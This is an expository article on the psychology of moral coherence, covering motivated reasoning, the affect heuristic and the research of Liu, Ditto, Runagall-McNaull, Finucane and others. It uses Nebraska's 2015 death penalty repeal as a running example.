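# How Moral Judgments Shape Factual Beliefs

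## Moral judgments, factual beliefs and two directions of influence

People who think an act is wrong also tend to think that it works badly, costs a lot and does a lot of harm. People who approve of the same act tend to expect good results from it. Psychologists have studied this pattern for decades and still argue about its cause. People may base their moral views on their beliefs about an act's consequences, but the moral view may also come first and shape those beliefs.

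In Nebraska's 2015 dispute over the death penalty, for example, people on both sides paired a moral judgment with a factual belief that supported it. On May 20 the legislature voted 32 to 15 to replace the death penalty with life in prison without parole. Governor Pete Ricketts, a Republican, vetoed the bill on May 26, and the legislature overrode the veto 30 to 19 the next day. Ricketts, who is Catholic, told reporters he was confident "that this aligns with Catholic catechism and that this aligns with public safety" (The Huffington Post, 2015). Nebraska's three Catholic bishops, who thought repeal reflected the teaching of their faith, replied that the death penalty neither deters crime nor makes the state safer (Catholic News Agency, 2015). In the override debate, Senator Krist called repeal a moral conviction and added that taking a life was the wrong way to keep citizens safe (Nebraska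 Legislature, *Floor Debate*, 2015).

The psychologists Liu, Wojcik and Ditto open *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* with this dispute because each camp believed it had both morality and the evidence on its side. One camp may have been right on both counts, but whether executions are wrong and whether they prevent murders are separate questions. Someone could think executions wrong and believe that they save lives, or think that murderers deserve to die and admit that executing them prevents no murders. Liu and colleagues report that few people in their surveys held such mixed views. Nebraska had a few people who did. Senator Scheer, for example, defended the death penalty almost entirely on the ground that some killers deserve it, and did not claim that it deters.

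### Moral judgments and factual beliefs

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, policy or person is right or wrong, good or bad. A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, such as how likely, costly, effective or harmful something is. A factual belief can be false. Ricketts and the bishops held opposite beliefs about public safety, so at least one side was wrong.

Many ordinary statements mix factual claims with moral judgments. When Ricketts warned that criminals would take repeal as a sign that Nebraska was "soft on crime", he was both predicting how they would interpret the law and criticising it. The word "effective" mixes the two less obviously. In the override debate, Senator Burke Harr went through three purposes that the US Supreme Court had accepted for the death penalty in 1976: making the offender harmless, deterring others, and retribution. Whether executions deter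 is a factual question, but whether they achieve retribution is mostly a moral one, since every execution of a murderer succeeds for someone who thinks murderers deserve death. Two people can therefore agree on all the crime statistics and still disagree about whether the death penalty "works" when a pollster asks. Researchers avoid most of this ambiguity by asking about one measurable outcome, such as the murder rate.

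### Two directions of influence

Sometimes a fact changes a moral view. The Marshall Project's *How Nebraska Repealed the Death Penalty* (2015) credits much of the momentum for repeal to lawmakers and citizens who favoured the death penalty in principle but stopped supporting it because they believed it had failed. They changed their verdict on the policy but, as far as the article shows, kept the principle.

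Philosophers might worry about this kind of reasoning because, as David Hume pointed out in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. The lawmakers' reasoning does not break this rule, because they combined a fact with a value they already held. Bishop Conley of Lincoln did so more explicitly. He told Catholic News Agency that the Church permits the death penalty in certain circumstances, especially when public safety requires it, and that Nebraska did not need it. His argument, stated a little more strictly, is that a state may execute murderers only if public safety requires it, that public safety in Nebraska does not require it, and that Nebraska therefore should not execute murderers. Someone who accepts the first premise but changes their mind about the second has good reason to change their conclusion too. Ricketts,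 who also appealed to the catechism, seems to have accepted something like the first premise and disputed the second.

In the opposite direction, a moral judgment changes a factual belief. Written out as an argument, "executions are wrong, so executions do not deter murder" looks like a plain mistake. How a would-be murderer reacts to the threat of execution depends on that person's fears, plans and odds of getting caught, not on whether the state has a moral right to kill.

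A moral judgment is sometimes evidence about consequences. Someone who condemned a practice years ago because of the harm it did, and has since forgotten the details, can reasonably infer from that judgment that the harm was considerable. A policy may also work worse because most people find it unjust and refuse to cooperate with it. Outside cases like these, a moral judgment is not evidence about consequences, and a person who treats it as evidence will hold false beliefs more often than necessary.

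Liu and colleagues think that people adjust their moral conclusions and factual beliefs to fit each other at the same time. The result is moral coherence, meaning that people believe an act they judge wrong has bad consequences and an act they judge right has good ones. Liu and colleagues expect factual beliefs to change more, since gut moral reactions are hard to change. A survey that finds the two beliefs together cannot show which came first, so experimenters try to shift only the moral view and then measure the factual one.

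### Motivated reasoning

The best-known explanation of how a moral view could have this effect is motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or recalls evidence. Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the idea.

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses those that seem most likely to produce it. A person can have both goals, and both can be strong.

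Morality can give people a directional goal indirectly. Opponents of the death penalty have no direct reason to hope that executions fail to deter murder. They hope so because, if every execution prevented several murders, opposing executions would mean accepting those deaths. Opponents who believe that executions prevent nothing never have to face that choice. Supporters are under similar pressure when the question is how often innocent people are executed.

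*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the points at which such a wish could affect a person's thinking. People may recall welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect is small on average and varies a lot between studies. They generally prefer to read things they agree with, though some seek out the other side to understand it or argue with it. The clearest findings are about evaluation. People rate the same kind of evidence more favourably when they like the conclusion it supports. They may apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome evidence, or they may accept welcome evidence after a quick look and examine unwelcome evidence until they find a flaw. In the second case, every flaw they find may be real, and the bias comes from the extra time they spend looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence.

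Kunda thought that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a seemingly reasonable justification for it. Other psychologists speak of an "illusion of objectivity", meaning that people who reason towards a preferred conclusion still want to look rational, to themselves as well as to others. People can therefore believe what they want more easily when the evidence is ambiguous.

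Nebraska's evidence on deterrence gave both sides a respectable argument. The state had last executed someone in 1997, and Harr counted three executions against 1,450 murders since Nebraska brought the death penalty back. An opponent can point out that the murders continued for decades with the penalty on the books. A supporter can answer that a punishment the state almost never carries out has never had a fair test. Voters who are wrong about deterrence will probably never find out, and the mistake has no personal consequences for them. By contrast, people who overrate their athletic talent, an example from Hutmacher and colleagues, find out as soon as they have to show it.

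### What looks like motivated reasoning

Other processes can produce the same match between moral views and factual beliefs without any wish at all.

One is ordinary updating by people who start from different beliefs. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder and another thinks it 20% likely. Both read a study that reports a deterrent effect. Both assume beforehand that 70% of such studies are sound and get the right answer, and that the rest report an effect half the time whatever the truth. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the first person should now be about 96% confident that executions deter murder, and the second about 59%. The first should also think the study 79% likely to be sound, and the second only 48%. Someone who saw only these two ratings of the study might well accuse the second person of bias, although both people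 began with the same opinion of such studies and applied the same rule.

The same difficulty arises outside this artificial example. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a judgment that looks biased could come from the desire or from the prior belief. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this "observational equivalence problem" and think that desires and prior beliefs probably both contribute. Even people who update correctly may start from a flawed belief. If the doubter's 20% came from reading good research, it is sensible to give a surprising study less weight. But if it came from a dislike of executions, that dislike will influence each new belief, even when the arithmetic is correct. Some philosophers and psychologists reject the Bayesian standard for this reason and hold that people should judge a study's methods without regard to its result. As Hutmacher and colleagues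 point out, no experiment can decide which standard people ought to follow.

People can also use a feeling as a shortcut to a factual belief. Most people asked whether executions deter murder have no figures to hand, and it is easier to consult how they feel about executions, so a bad feeling becomes a low estimate of deterrence. When people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from one overall feeling about it, psychologists call this the affect heuristic. If the feeling is moral disapproval, this is a case of the reverse influence, because the disapproval has changed a factual belief. It is not motivated reasoning, because the person has no stake in the answer. The person should therefore give up the estimate fairly easily on seeing good figures, whereas someone with a stake in the answer should resist.

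Finally, people may give answers that they do not believe. A respondent who hates the death penalty may tell a pollster that it has no effect on crime as a way of saying "I'm against it". The moral judgment would then have changed the survey answer, but perhaps not the factual belief. The same may be true of the public statements from Nebraska. Ricketts and the senators were trying to win a vote, so they had good reason to claim both morality and safety, whatever they privately thought about deterrence. Researchers sometimes pay respondents for correct answers to see whether partisan answers disappear. The results are hard to interpret, because payment might make people report what they already believed, or it might give them a stronger accuracy goal, so that they reason better.

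### The factual-correction claim

The direction of influence matters for a popular account of moral change, the factual-correction claim. It holds that moral views change, and improve, largely because people give up false factual beliefs. On this account, people accept a bad practice because they are mistaken about its effects or its victims, and they turn against it when they learn better. The claim is attractive partly because it makes moral disagreement seem easier to resolve. If Ricketts and the bishops shared a principle and differed only over public safety, good research on public safety should bring them closer to agreement.

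Jason Emerson, an Episcopal priest in Omaha who ran a petition for repeal, reasoned this way. He told The Huffington Post it was shocking to see a governor with a successful business career go against the data. In Christianity Today's *Nebraska Death Penalty Repealed with Outspoken Christian Support* (2015), he predicted that Nebraskans would endorse repeal if they could vote on it, many out of faith, but also because they were pragmatic and could see that the penalty did nothing for public safety. Governor Ricketts then helped finance a petition drive that put the question to voters, and in November 2016 they restored the death penalty, as the Associated Press reported in *Nebraska Voters Have Reinstated the Death Penalty* (2016). One referendum cannot refute the factual-correction claim, since many voters may never have seen the evidence on deterrence, and others may have agreed with Emerson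 about it but still voted for retribution.

The influence of moral judgments on factual beliefs is a more serious threat to the claim, which needs moral views to depend on factual beliefs. If the dependence runs the other way, a disagreement about deterrence can look like the source of a moral disagreement when it is actually a result. People will then resist factual corrections because of the moral judgment those corrections were supposed to change. Even a successful correction may change little, because someone who concedes that executions deter can still oppose them and cite cost or wrongful convictions instead. The historical record also becomes harder to interpret. If a society came to condemn a practice and to believe that it was harmful at about the same time, the condemnation may have come first.

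Correction can still be useful. Both directions can operate in the same person, and how much a correction achieves depends on their relative strength. If The Marshall Project described them accurately, the conservatives who stopped supporting Nebraska's death penalty did so because they accepted an unwelcome fact about a policy they had favoured in principle.

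## Why condemned acts are also judged ineffective and costly

The Nebraska conservatives who turned against the death penalty changed their moral judgment to fit the facts. Liu and colleagues think people more often change their factual beliefs to fit their moral judgments, and they use moral dilemmas to explain why.

### How a dilemma disappears

One example is the footbridge problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people say that pushing him is wrong, although they can see that one death is better than five. Condemning the push as wrong in itself, whatever the consequences, is a deontological judgment, while approving of it because it saves four lives on balance is a consequentialist one.

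Researchers who use such problems have usually assumed that people struggle to reach a conclusion and then accept its drawback. Liu and colleagues doubt that people accept the drawback for long. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that people dislike holding conflicting thoughts and try to resolve the conflict, and Liu and colleagues see no reason why moral thoughts should be an exception.

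A person torn over the footbridge dilemma could resolve the conflict by deciding that pushing the man is acceptable. That is hard, because the revulsion comes from intuition, which reasoning does little to change. Beliefs about how much harm and good pushing would do are easier to change. The person might dwell on the man's pain and his family's grief, and then start to doubt that one man, however large, would stop a trolley. If he probably wouldn't, pushing him would probably just add a sixth death, so the person no longer has to choose between following the intuition and saving five lives. Liu and colleagues call this "motivated consequentialism". The person has a good argument from consequences, but arrived at it after judging the act wrong.

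Dan Kahan, a law professor who discussed this research for the Cultural Cognition Project, points out that arguments from consequences tend to rest on contested guesses about how people will behave, so they are easy to adjust to fit a moral judgment. He suspects that careful reasoners are, if anything, more prone to the bias because they are better at fitting inconclusive evidence to the conclusion they want.

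### Footbridges, condoms and interrogations

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for this pattern in the footbridge problem. Participants who found it inherently immoral to sacrifice one person for several thought the push was less likely to stop the trolley, and expected the man pushed to suffer more pain, than participants who found it acceptable. Because the man is imaginary, the two groups could not have learned different facts about him. But they may have started with different guesses about what would happen, and some may have condemned the push because they thought it would fail.

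Liu and Ditto used real policies in their second study. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, 1,567 visitors to the research website yourmorals.org judged four practices in random order. Conservatives generally accept capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, while liberals generally accept embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. With this mix, greater pessimism in one political camp could not by itself produce a match between moral views and factual beliefs.

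Liu and Ditto wanted to measure inherent morality, their term for how right or wrong an act is apart from its consequences. Participants rated, from one to seven, how morally wrong they thought each practice was, and how wrong they thought it was even if it proved effective. For capital punishment, the second rating concerned the claim that the death penalty is morally wrong even if it prevents violent crime. Participants then answered questions about costs and benefits, such as how well executions deter crime and how likely wrongful convictions are.

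On all four issues, participants who thought a practice more inherently immoral expected fewer benefits and more costs from it. Those who thought condom education wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were less confident that condoms prevent either, and more inclined to believe that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex. Liu and colleagues describe the relation as strong and consistent, and report the same pattern for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage. For instance, people who thought same-sex marriage right expected legalisation to bring economic benefits and doubted that it would lead to polygamy. Few of them can have had data on the economic effects, so most were probably guessing in line with their moral views.

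The match was tighter among participants who held their view with more moral conviction, who thought they knew more about the issue, and who were more conservative. The result for self-rated knowledge, which Liu and Ditto called "particularly disheartening", is awkward for anyone who hopes that informed citizens will separate the two questions. But participants who thought they knew more were not necessarily better informed. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments without making them more accurate. Confidence predicted accuracy especially poorly when the facts contradicted a strongly moralised belief.

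The result for conservatism deserves less weight. Liu and Ditto stressed that these differences were modest, and they found a significant match among liberals too. Kahan counts the result as some evidence that conservatives are more biased, but thinks the rest of the literature much better supports the view that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased. Ditto's laboratory has since published findings that support each view, as Ditto and colleagues (2019) acknowledge.

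An experiment on interrogation comes closer to showing that people interpret the same facts differently. Ames and Lee (2015), whose work Liu and colleagues describe, had participants read about a terrorist plot that the authorities foiled with information from a prisoner, who gave some of it under coercion and some without. Participants who thought "enhanced" interrogation morally acceptable rated the coerced information as more valuable than the rest. Everyone read the same story, so different news sources cannot explain the result, but different expectations can. Someone who already believed that harsh interrogation works, and accepted it for that reason, would be inclined to think that the coerced information had done more to stop the plot.

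### Consistent consequentialists

The same doubt applies to all these correlations. Perhaps people condemn the death penalty because they believe it has few benefits and many drawbacks. They would then be reasoning from facts to a moral verdict, as good consequentialists should.

Liu and Ditto's question about inherent morality partly answers this objection. Suppose a man opposes the death penalty only because he thinks it fails to prevent crime. He should say no when asked whether it would be wrong even if it did prevent crime. A supporter who cares only about preventing crime should also say no. But people's answers vary with their beliefs about deterrence, which would not happen if everyone reasoned like these two.

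The question has a gap, though, because it fixes the benefits of a practice and leaves the costs open. A consequentialist who believes that courts often condemn innocent people can consistently call the death penalty wrong even if it prevents crime. Similarly, a parent who thinks that condom lessons lead to more teenage sex, and that teenage sex does harm, can object to the lessons even if they prevent pregnancies. So the link between inherent morality and expected costs is much weaker evidence that moral judgments shape factual beliefs than the link between inherent morality and the benefit participants were asked to assume. Even that second link is open to doubt, because participants may have ignored the "even if" and simply reported how much they disliked the practice. People are not always good at answering a hypothetical whose premise they think is false.

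A correlation could also arise without anyone adjusting one belief to fit the other. Someone raised in a church or a party may adopt its moral position on stem cells together with its factual claims about them. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto allow for this in *What is right is right*, which gives a three-part account of how ideology shapes factual belief. People first invest an issue with moral significance, then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluation, which the paper calls "factualization". The third part is socialization. A person who learns both the moral position and the factual claims from others may never have gone through factualization.

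The closer match between moral judgments and factual beliefs among people with strong convictions does not show which explanation is right either. Liu and colleagues would expect it, since people who care more have more reason to want their beliefs to fit. But people who care about an issue have probably also thought about it longer, and a thoughtful consequentialist's moral judgments should match their factual beliefs better than a careless one's. Liu and Ditto then tested the explanations against each other using essays that discussed only the morality of capital punishment.

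### Beliefs as a network

Coherence theorists picture the mutual adjustment of verdicts and factual beliefs as a network. Each belief, value or feeling is a node, which a person can accept or reject to some degree. Positive links join nodes that support each other and negative links join nodes that conflict, so accepting one node raises acceptance of those it supports and lowers acceptance of those it conflicts with. All the nodes adjust to their neighbours repeatedly until their levels of acceptance stop changing. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024) apply this picture to moral judgment in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*. In their view, making a judgment involves both choosing an option and revising the beliefs and values that bear on the judgment.

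Suppose a woman firmly believes that executions are wrong, half suspects that they deter murder, and has no opinion about whether courts often condemn innocent people. On a scale from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance), these beliefs start at 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The belief that executions are wrong has a negative link to the belief that they deter murder and a positive link to the belief that courts often condemn innocent people. The two factual beliefs are not linked to each other.

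In each round, every node takes a new value that mixes its starting value with the average pull of its neighbours. A neighbour on a positive link pulls towards its own value, and a neighbour on a negative link pulls towards the opposite value. The moral judgment is the stubborn one here, so "wrong" keeps 90% of its starting value and takes 10% from its neighbours. The factual beliefs take half from each. The belief in deterrence therefore moves in the first round to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2. (Published models use more complicated rules, but the principle is the same.)

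| Belief | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions are wrong | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Executions deter murder | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Courts often condemn innocent people | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

She has learned nothing new about deterrence or wrongful convictions, but she now doubts deterrence and believes in wrongful convictions. Her moral judgment has hardly changed. A man who starts with the same two factual beliefs but thinks executions are right (−0.8) ends up at 0.58 on deterrence and −0.38 on wrongful convictions. After thinking the matter over, they disagree about both.

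The result depends on which nodes are stubborn. If the factual beliefs keep 90% of their starting values and the moral judgment keeps only half, the woman's judgment that executions are wrong falls from 0.80 to 0.33, while her belief in deterrence falls only from 0.40 to 0.33. This is closer to the case of the Nebraska conservatives, who changed their verdict because of a fact. In either case, if many people were surveyed after their beliefs had settled, those who condemned executions would also tend to doubt deterrence. The network makes the theory precise, but it is not by itself evidence that moral judgments are the stubborn part.

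### Choosing whether to open a coal mine

Runagall-McNaull and colleagues measured the same people's beliefs before and after a decision, in two studies with 851 participants in all. Participants played the leader of a developing country who must approve or reject a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it, each making seven claims. Some claims concerned facts, such as whether the mine would create many jobs or very few, and others concerned values, such as whether the government should care mainly about human welfare or the environment. Participants rated all 14 claims before they heard about the mine, mixed in with 16 irrelevant ones to disguise the connection, and rated the 14 again afterwards.

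In the first study, 251 people in Britain split almost evenly, with 132 against the mine and 118 for it. Those who approved the mine came to agree more with the claims in its favour and less with the claims against it, while those who rejected it did the reverse. Judging by the statistics that Runagall-McNaull and colleagues report, people's choices account for about 31% of the variation in how their beliefs shifted. Both groups had heard the same two advisers, so their beliefs diverged without separate echo chambers.

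Runagall-McNaull and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fit that other coherence theorists usually treat as one. "Coherence" is the fit among the beliefs on one side of the argument. With ratings from −1 to +1, each pair of beliefs contributes 1 minus the difference between their ratings, so a pair rated 0.8 and 0.6 adds 0.8, while a pair rated 0.8 and −0.8 subtracts 0.6. "Consistency" is the fit between the beliefs and the choice, which they calculate for each side by adding up the ratings. A leader who firmly rejects all seven arguments for the mine and approves it anyway has coherent beliefs that are inconsistent with the decision.

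Both measures rose independently of each other between the two sets of ratings. People whose beliefs were less coherent at the start found the decision harder, and people whose beliefs were more consistent with their choice at the end felt more confident in it. The final beliefs also predicted the choice much better than the initial ones did, so a psychologist who predicts someone's verdict from values measured beforehand may be using values that the person is about to revise. *Causal coherence*, a longer account of the same two studies, adds that the beliefs became more strongly connected to one another as people reached a judgment.

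In the second study, Runagall-McNaull and colleagues divided 600 Melbourne students into four groups to test whether people had simply picked an option and then adjusted their beliefs to justify it. One group repeated the original procedure. Another considered the dilemma but rated the claims again before reporting any choice, and their beliefs diverged in the same way. A third group read about a poor country with unused coal, environmental worries and pressing human needs, but the text did not present these concerns as conflicting. Their beliefs shifted somewhat, but in the same direction whichever choice they later made. The fourth group read a history of pasta, and their beliefs did not change. Holyoak and Powell, psychologists who also explain moral reasoning by coherence, had suggested that any task requiring attention and comprehension would trigger the process, but these results suggest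 that people need to face a trade-off.

Runagall-McNaull and colleagues conclude that the shifts in belief help produce the judgment. That is plausible, but students who had not yet reported a choice may well have made one privately while reading. The studies also did not assign choices at random. A participant who found one adviser's arguments more convincing would naturally come to believe that adviser's claims and choose accordingly, and this ordinary persuasion would also make the two camps' beliefs diverge. In addition, the main measure averages claims about jobs with claims about what a government should care about, so participants' values may have shifted more than their factual beliefs. The studies are good evidence that people's beliefs become more consistent with a decision while they are making it, but weaker evidence that a moral judgment changes factual beliefs to fit it.

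It is also unclear how long the changes last. Runagall-McNaull and colleagues cite some evidence that revised beliefs can affect other judgments for several hours. But people have disagreed about the facts of capital punishment for decades. If coherence maintains that disagreement, people must either keep their revised beliefs or revise them again each time the subject comes up.

### The failed replication of a dissonance experiment

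The idea that people try to make their beliefs fit together owes much to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, and Festinger argued that it pushes people to remove the inconsistency. In the best-known experiments, researchers got people to act against their own opinions. Participants who did so for a small reward later changed their opinions to match their actions, while those who got a large reward did not, supposedly because the money gave them a sufficient reason for what they did. Later researchers varied how free participants were to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. People who feel free to refuse can't blame anyone else for what they did, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinions more.

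*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 recruits. Students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, such as a rise in their own tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some of them that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to begin. The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference between the groups was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The replication was modeled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations with ten people in each group.

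Critics replied that students simply told to write still felt moderately free, and so may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that freedom was higher in this group than in most earlier experiments, but point out that it was higher still in nine earlier studies whose results researchers had read as support for the theory. They also agree that the failure of one procedure does not refute dissonance theory as a whole. Still, the older evidence from that procedure looks poor. In the earlier studies they collected, the median group had 13.5 participants, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

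This result is compatible with a theory of moral coherence. The people in Liu and Ditto's survey had done nothing they needed to excuse, and the findings did not depend on whether they, or the leaders of imaginary coal-rich countries, felt free to refuse a task. The correlations and the shifts in belief would stand even if freedom of choice never affected anyone's opinions.

The theory's account of motive is more open to doubt. Liu and colleagues rely on half a century of research, starting with Festinger, for their claim that mental conflict is unstable and that people are driven to reduce it. One of the main experimental findings behind that claim now looks much weaker. The network model does not depend on the claim, since nodes can adjust to one another whether or not the person feels uncomfortable. Psychologists use the same kind of network to explain perception, where people have no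 conclusion to defend. The coal-mine studies do not show whether discomfort drives the adjustment. People with clashing beliefs found the choice harder, but they might have been uncomfortable or just had more to work out.

If discomfort does not cause moral coherence, then moral coherence is more an automatic habit of making moral judgments and factual beliefs consistent than a form of motivated reasoning. In that case, the factual mistakes it produces should be easier to correct.

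Vaidis and colleagues did find one change of opinion. Students who had argued for the unwelcome policy ended up somewhat less hostile to it than students who had written about something else, whether or not the experimenters had stressed their freedom to choose. They may have felt some dissonance either way, as the critics think. A simpler possibility is that they spent five minutes looking for good arguments and were partly persuaded by the ones they found.

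## How liking and dislike link perceived risks to perceived benefits

People who judge a technology risky also tend to judge it less beneficial, even when it is something few of them would call immoral, such as natural gas or a food preservative. This is odd because risk and benefit are usually separate matters. The fun of roller-blading, for example, has little to do with the chance of colliding with a car. Across many activities, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because very useful activities can be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban useless ones that are very dangerous. In surveys, however, people have rated smoking, alcohol and food additives high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays low in risk and high in benefit.

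Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, used two different measures and found that perceived risk tended to be lower when perceived benefit was higher. They linked this pattern to whether people liked or disliked an activity overall. People who liked it tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the reverse.

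It is again unclear whether people see risks in a technology because they dislike it or dislike it because they have thought about its risks. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey in which people rated statements about AI. They saw the riskier topics as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. A statistical model that included both ratings accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how positively they saw the topics overall. One feeling could have shaped both ratings, but we would also expect so close a fit if people formed their overall opinion by subtracting the risks from the benefits.

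### One feeling behind two estimates

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explained the pattern by the affect heuristic, in which feeling comes before the judgments of risk and benefit. In this account, a person's mental images of nuclear power carry good or bad feelings, which combine into an overall impression. The person uses this impression to judge both risk and benefit, so a bad impression makes the risk look high and the benefit low.

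Finucane and colleagues also considered an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. When asked how risky cars are, people might deliberately weigh the benefits against the risks and report the net result. They would then give dangerous but useful things a low risk rating, so high benefit ratings would again go with low risk ratings.

To separate these explanations, Finucane and colleagues limited how long some people had to answer. Consulting a feeling is quicker and easier than working out a net risk, so people under time pressure should rely more on the feeling, and their risk and benefit ratings should be more closely linked. At the University of Western Australia, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to explosives. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock counted down 5.2 seconds, then the computer beeped until they answered. The others could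 take as long as they liked.

The hurried students' ratings of risk and benefit had a stronger negative correlation. Within each student's ratings, the correlation averaged −0.45 with the clock and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The contrast was larger when Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation across students for each item. These correlations averaged −0.37 with the clock and −0.12 without it, and for alcoholic drinks they were −0.71 and 0.07. Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation, since random errors usually push correlations towards zero. But the time pressure was mild. Students with the clock spent about 4.4 seconds on each rating and the others about 5.5, and a difference of one second is probably too small to make students rely on gut feeling instead of analysis. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the size of the effect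 is also very uncertain.

### Information about one side only

The second experiment tested whether one feeling produces both estimates. If it does, news that improves the feeling should lower perceived risk and raise perceived benefit, even if the news concerns only one of them. Someone who judged risk and benefit separately would change only the estimate that the news was about.

Finucane and colleagues gave 213 University of Oregon students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low. The students rated both risk and benefit on ten-point scales before and after reading. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of the benefit from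 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. For each of the twelve combinations of text and technology, they compared the change in the rating that the text addressed with the change in the other rating. The correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original study. But the average changes for the four kinds of text fit the theory less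 well.

| Text | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits came to see it as less beneficial but not as riskier. In the original study, the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives also did not raise perceived risk.

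Perceived risk was also easier to change directly. In a model that adjusted for people's earlier ratings, the high-risk and low-risk texts produced a difference of about 2.8 points in risk ratings, while the texts about benefits produced a difference of about 2.3 points in benefit ratings. The two kinds of text differed much more in how they affected the other rating. The texts about risk produced a 1.75-point difference in benefit ratings, but the texts about benefits produced only about a half-point difference in risk ratings.

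Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not stir much feeling. In their text on natural gas, they explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, which gives readers little reason to dislike it. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, and that this knowledge may counteract any feeling the information does stir.

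### Inferring one from the other

People can also reason from risk to benefit without relying on feelings. The high-risk text on nuclear power warned that its waste would need protection for thousands of years. A reader could sensibly conclude that nuclear power does less good on balance, because someone has to pay for the protection. The Oregon students were rating the benefit "to US society as a whole", and that wording may have encouraged this reasoning. Efendic and colleagues dropped the phrase for their British participants and found much the same pattern, so the phrase cannot fully explain it. But people may still take "beneficial" to mean beneficial on balance, or take "risky" and "beneficial" to mean little more than bad and good.

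None of these inferences explains all four results. If people reason that societies tolerate danger only when the benefits justify it, then a high risk should make a technology look more beneficial, but it looked less beneficial. If they subtract benefits from risks, low benefits should make it look riskier, but they did not. The affect heuristic does not easily explain this second result either, unless the low-benefit texts left people's feelings about the technologies unchanged. Neither team measured those feelings. Efendic and colleagues therefore consider their result strong evidence that information about one attribute can change judgments of the other, but not direct evidence that feelings cause the change.

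The American participants reported their general mood. Those in a more pleasant mood showed a stronger link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, perhaps because people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts. Earlier researchers found that inducing a bad mood also strengthened the link, so the role of mood remains unclear.

### Comparing items and comparing people

Researchers measure the inverse relationship in two ways. They can average everyone's ratings of each activity and check whether the activities rated riskier are also rated less beneficial, which gives a correlation across activities. Or they can take a single activity and check whether the people who find it riskier also find it less beneficial, which gives a correlation across people.

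Perceived risk and perceived benefit can be negatively correlated across items but positively correlated across people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rate the risk and benefit of cigarettes and solar power from one to seven. For cigarettes, Ann gives 5 for risk and 1 for benefit, Ben gives 6 and 2, and Cal gives 7 and 3. For solar power, Ann gives 1 and 5, Ben gives 2 and 6, and Cal gives 3 and 7. On average, cigarettes score 6 for risk and 2 for benefit, while solar power scores 2 and 6, so the item rated riskier is rated less beneficial. But within each item, the people who see more risk also see more benefit.

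People who argue about the death penalty disagree about a single practice, so for moral disputes the correlation between perceived risk and benefit across people matters more than the correlation across items. The correlation across people can be much weaker. Among the students in Finucane and colleagues' study who were not under time pressure, the correlation was −0.75 across items but averaged only −0.12 across people.

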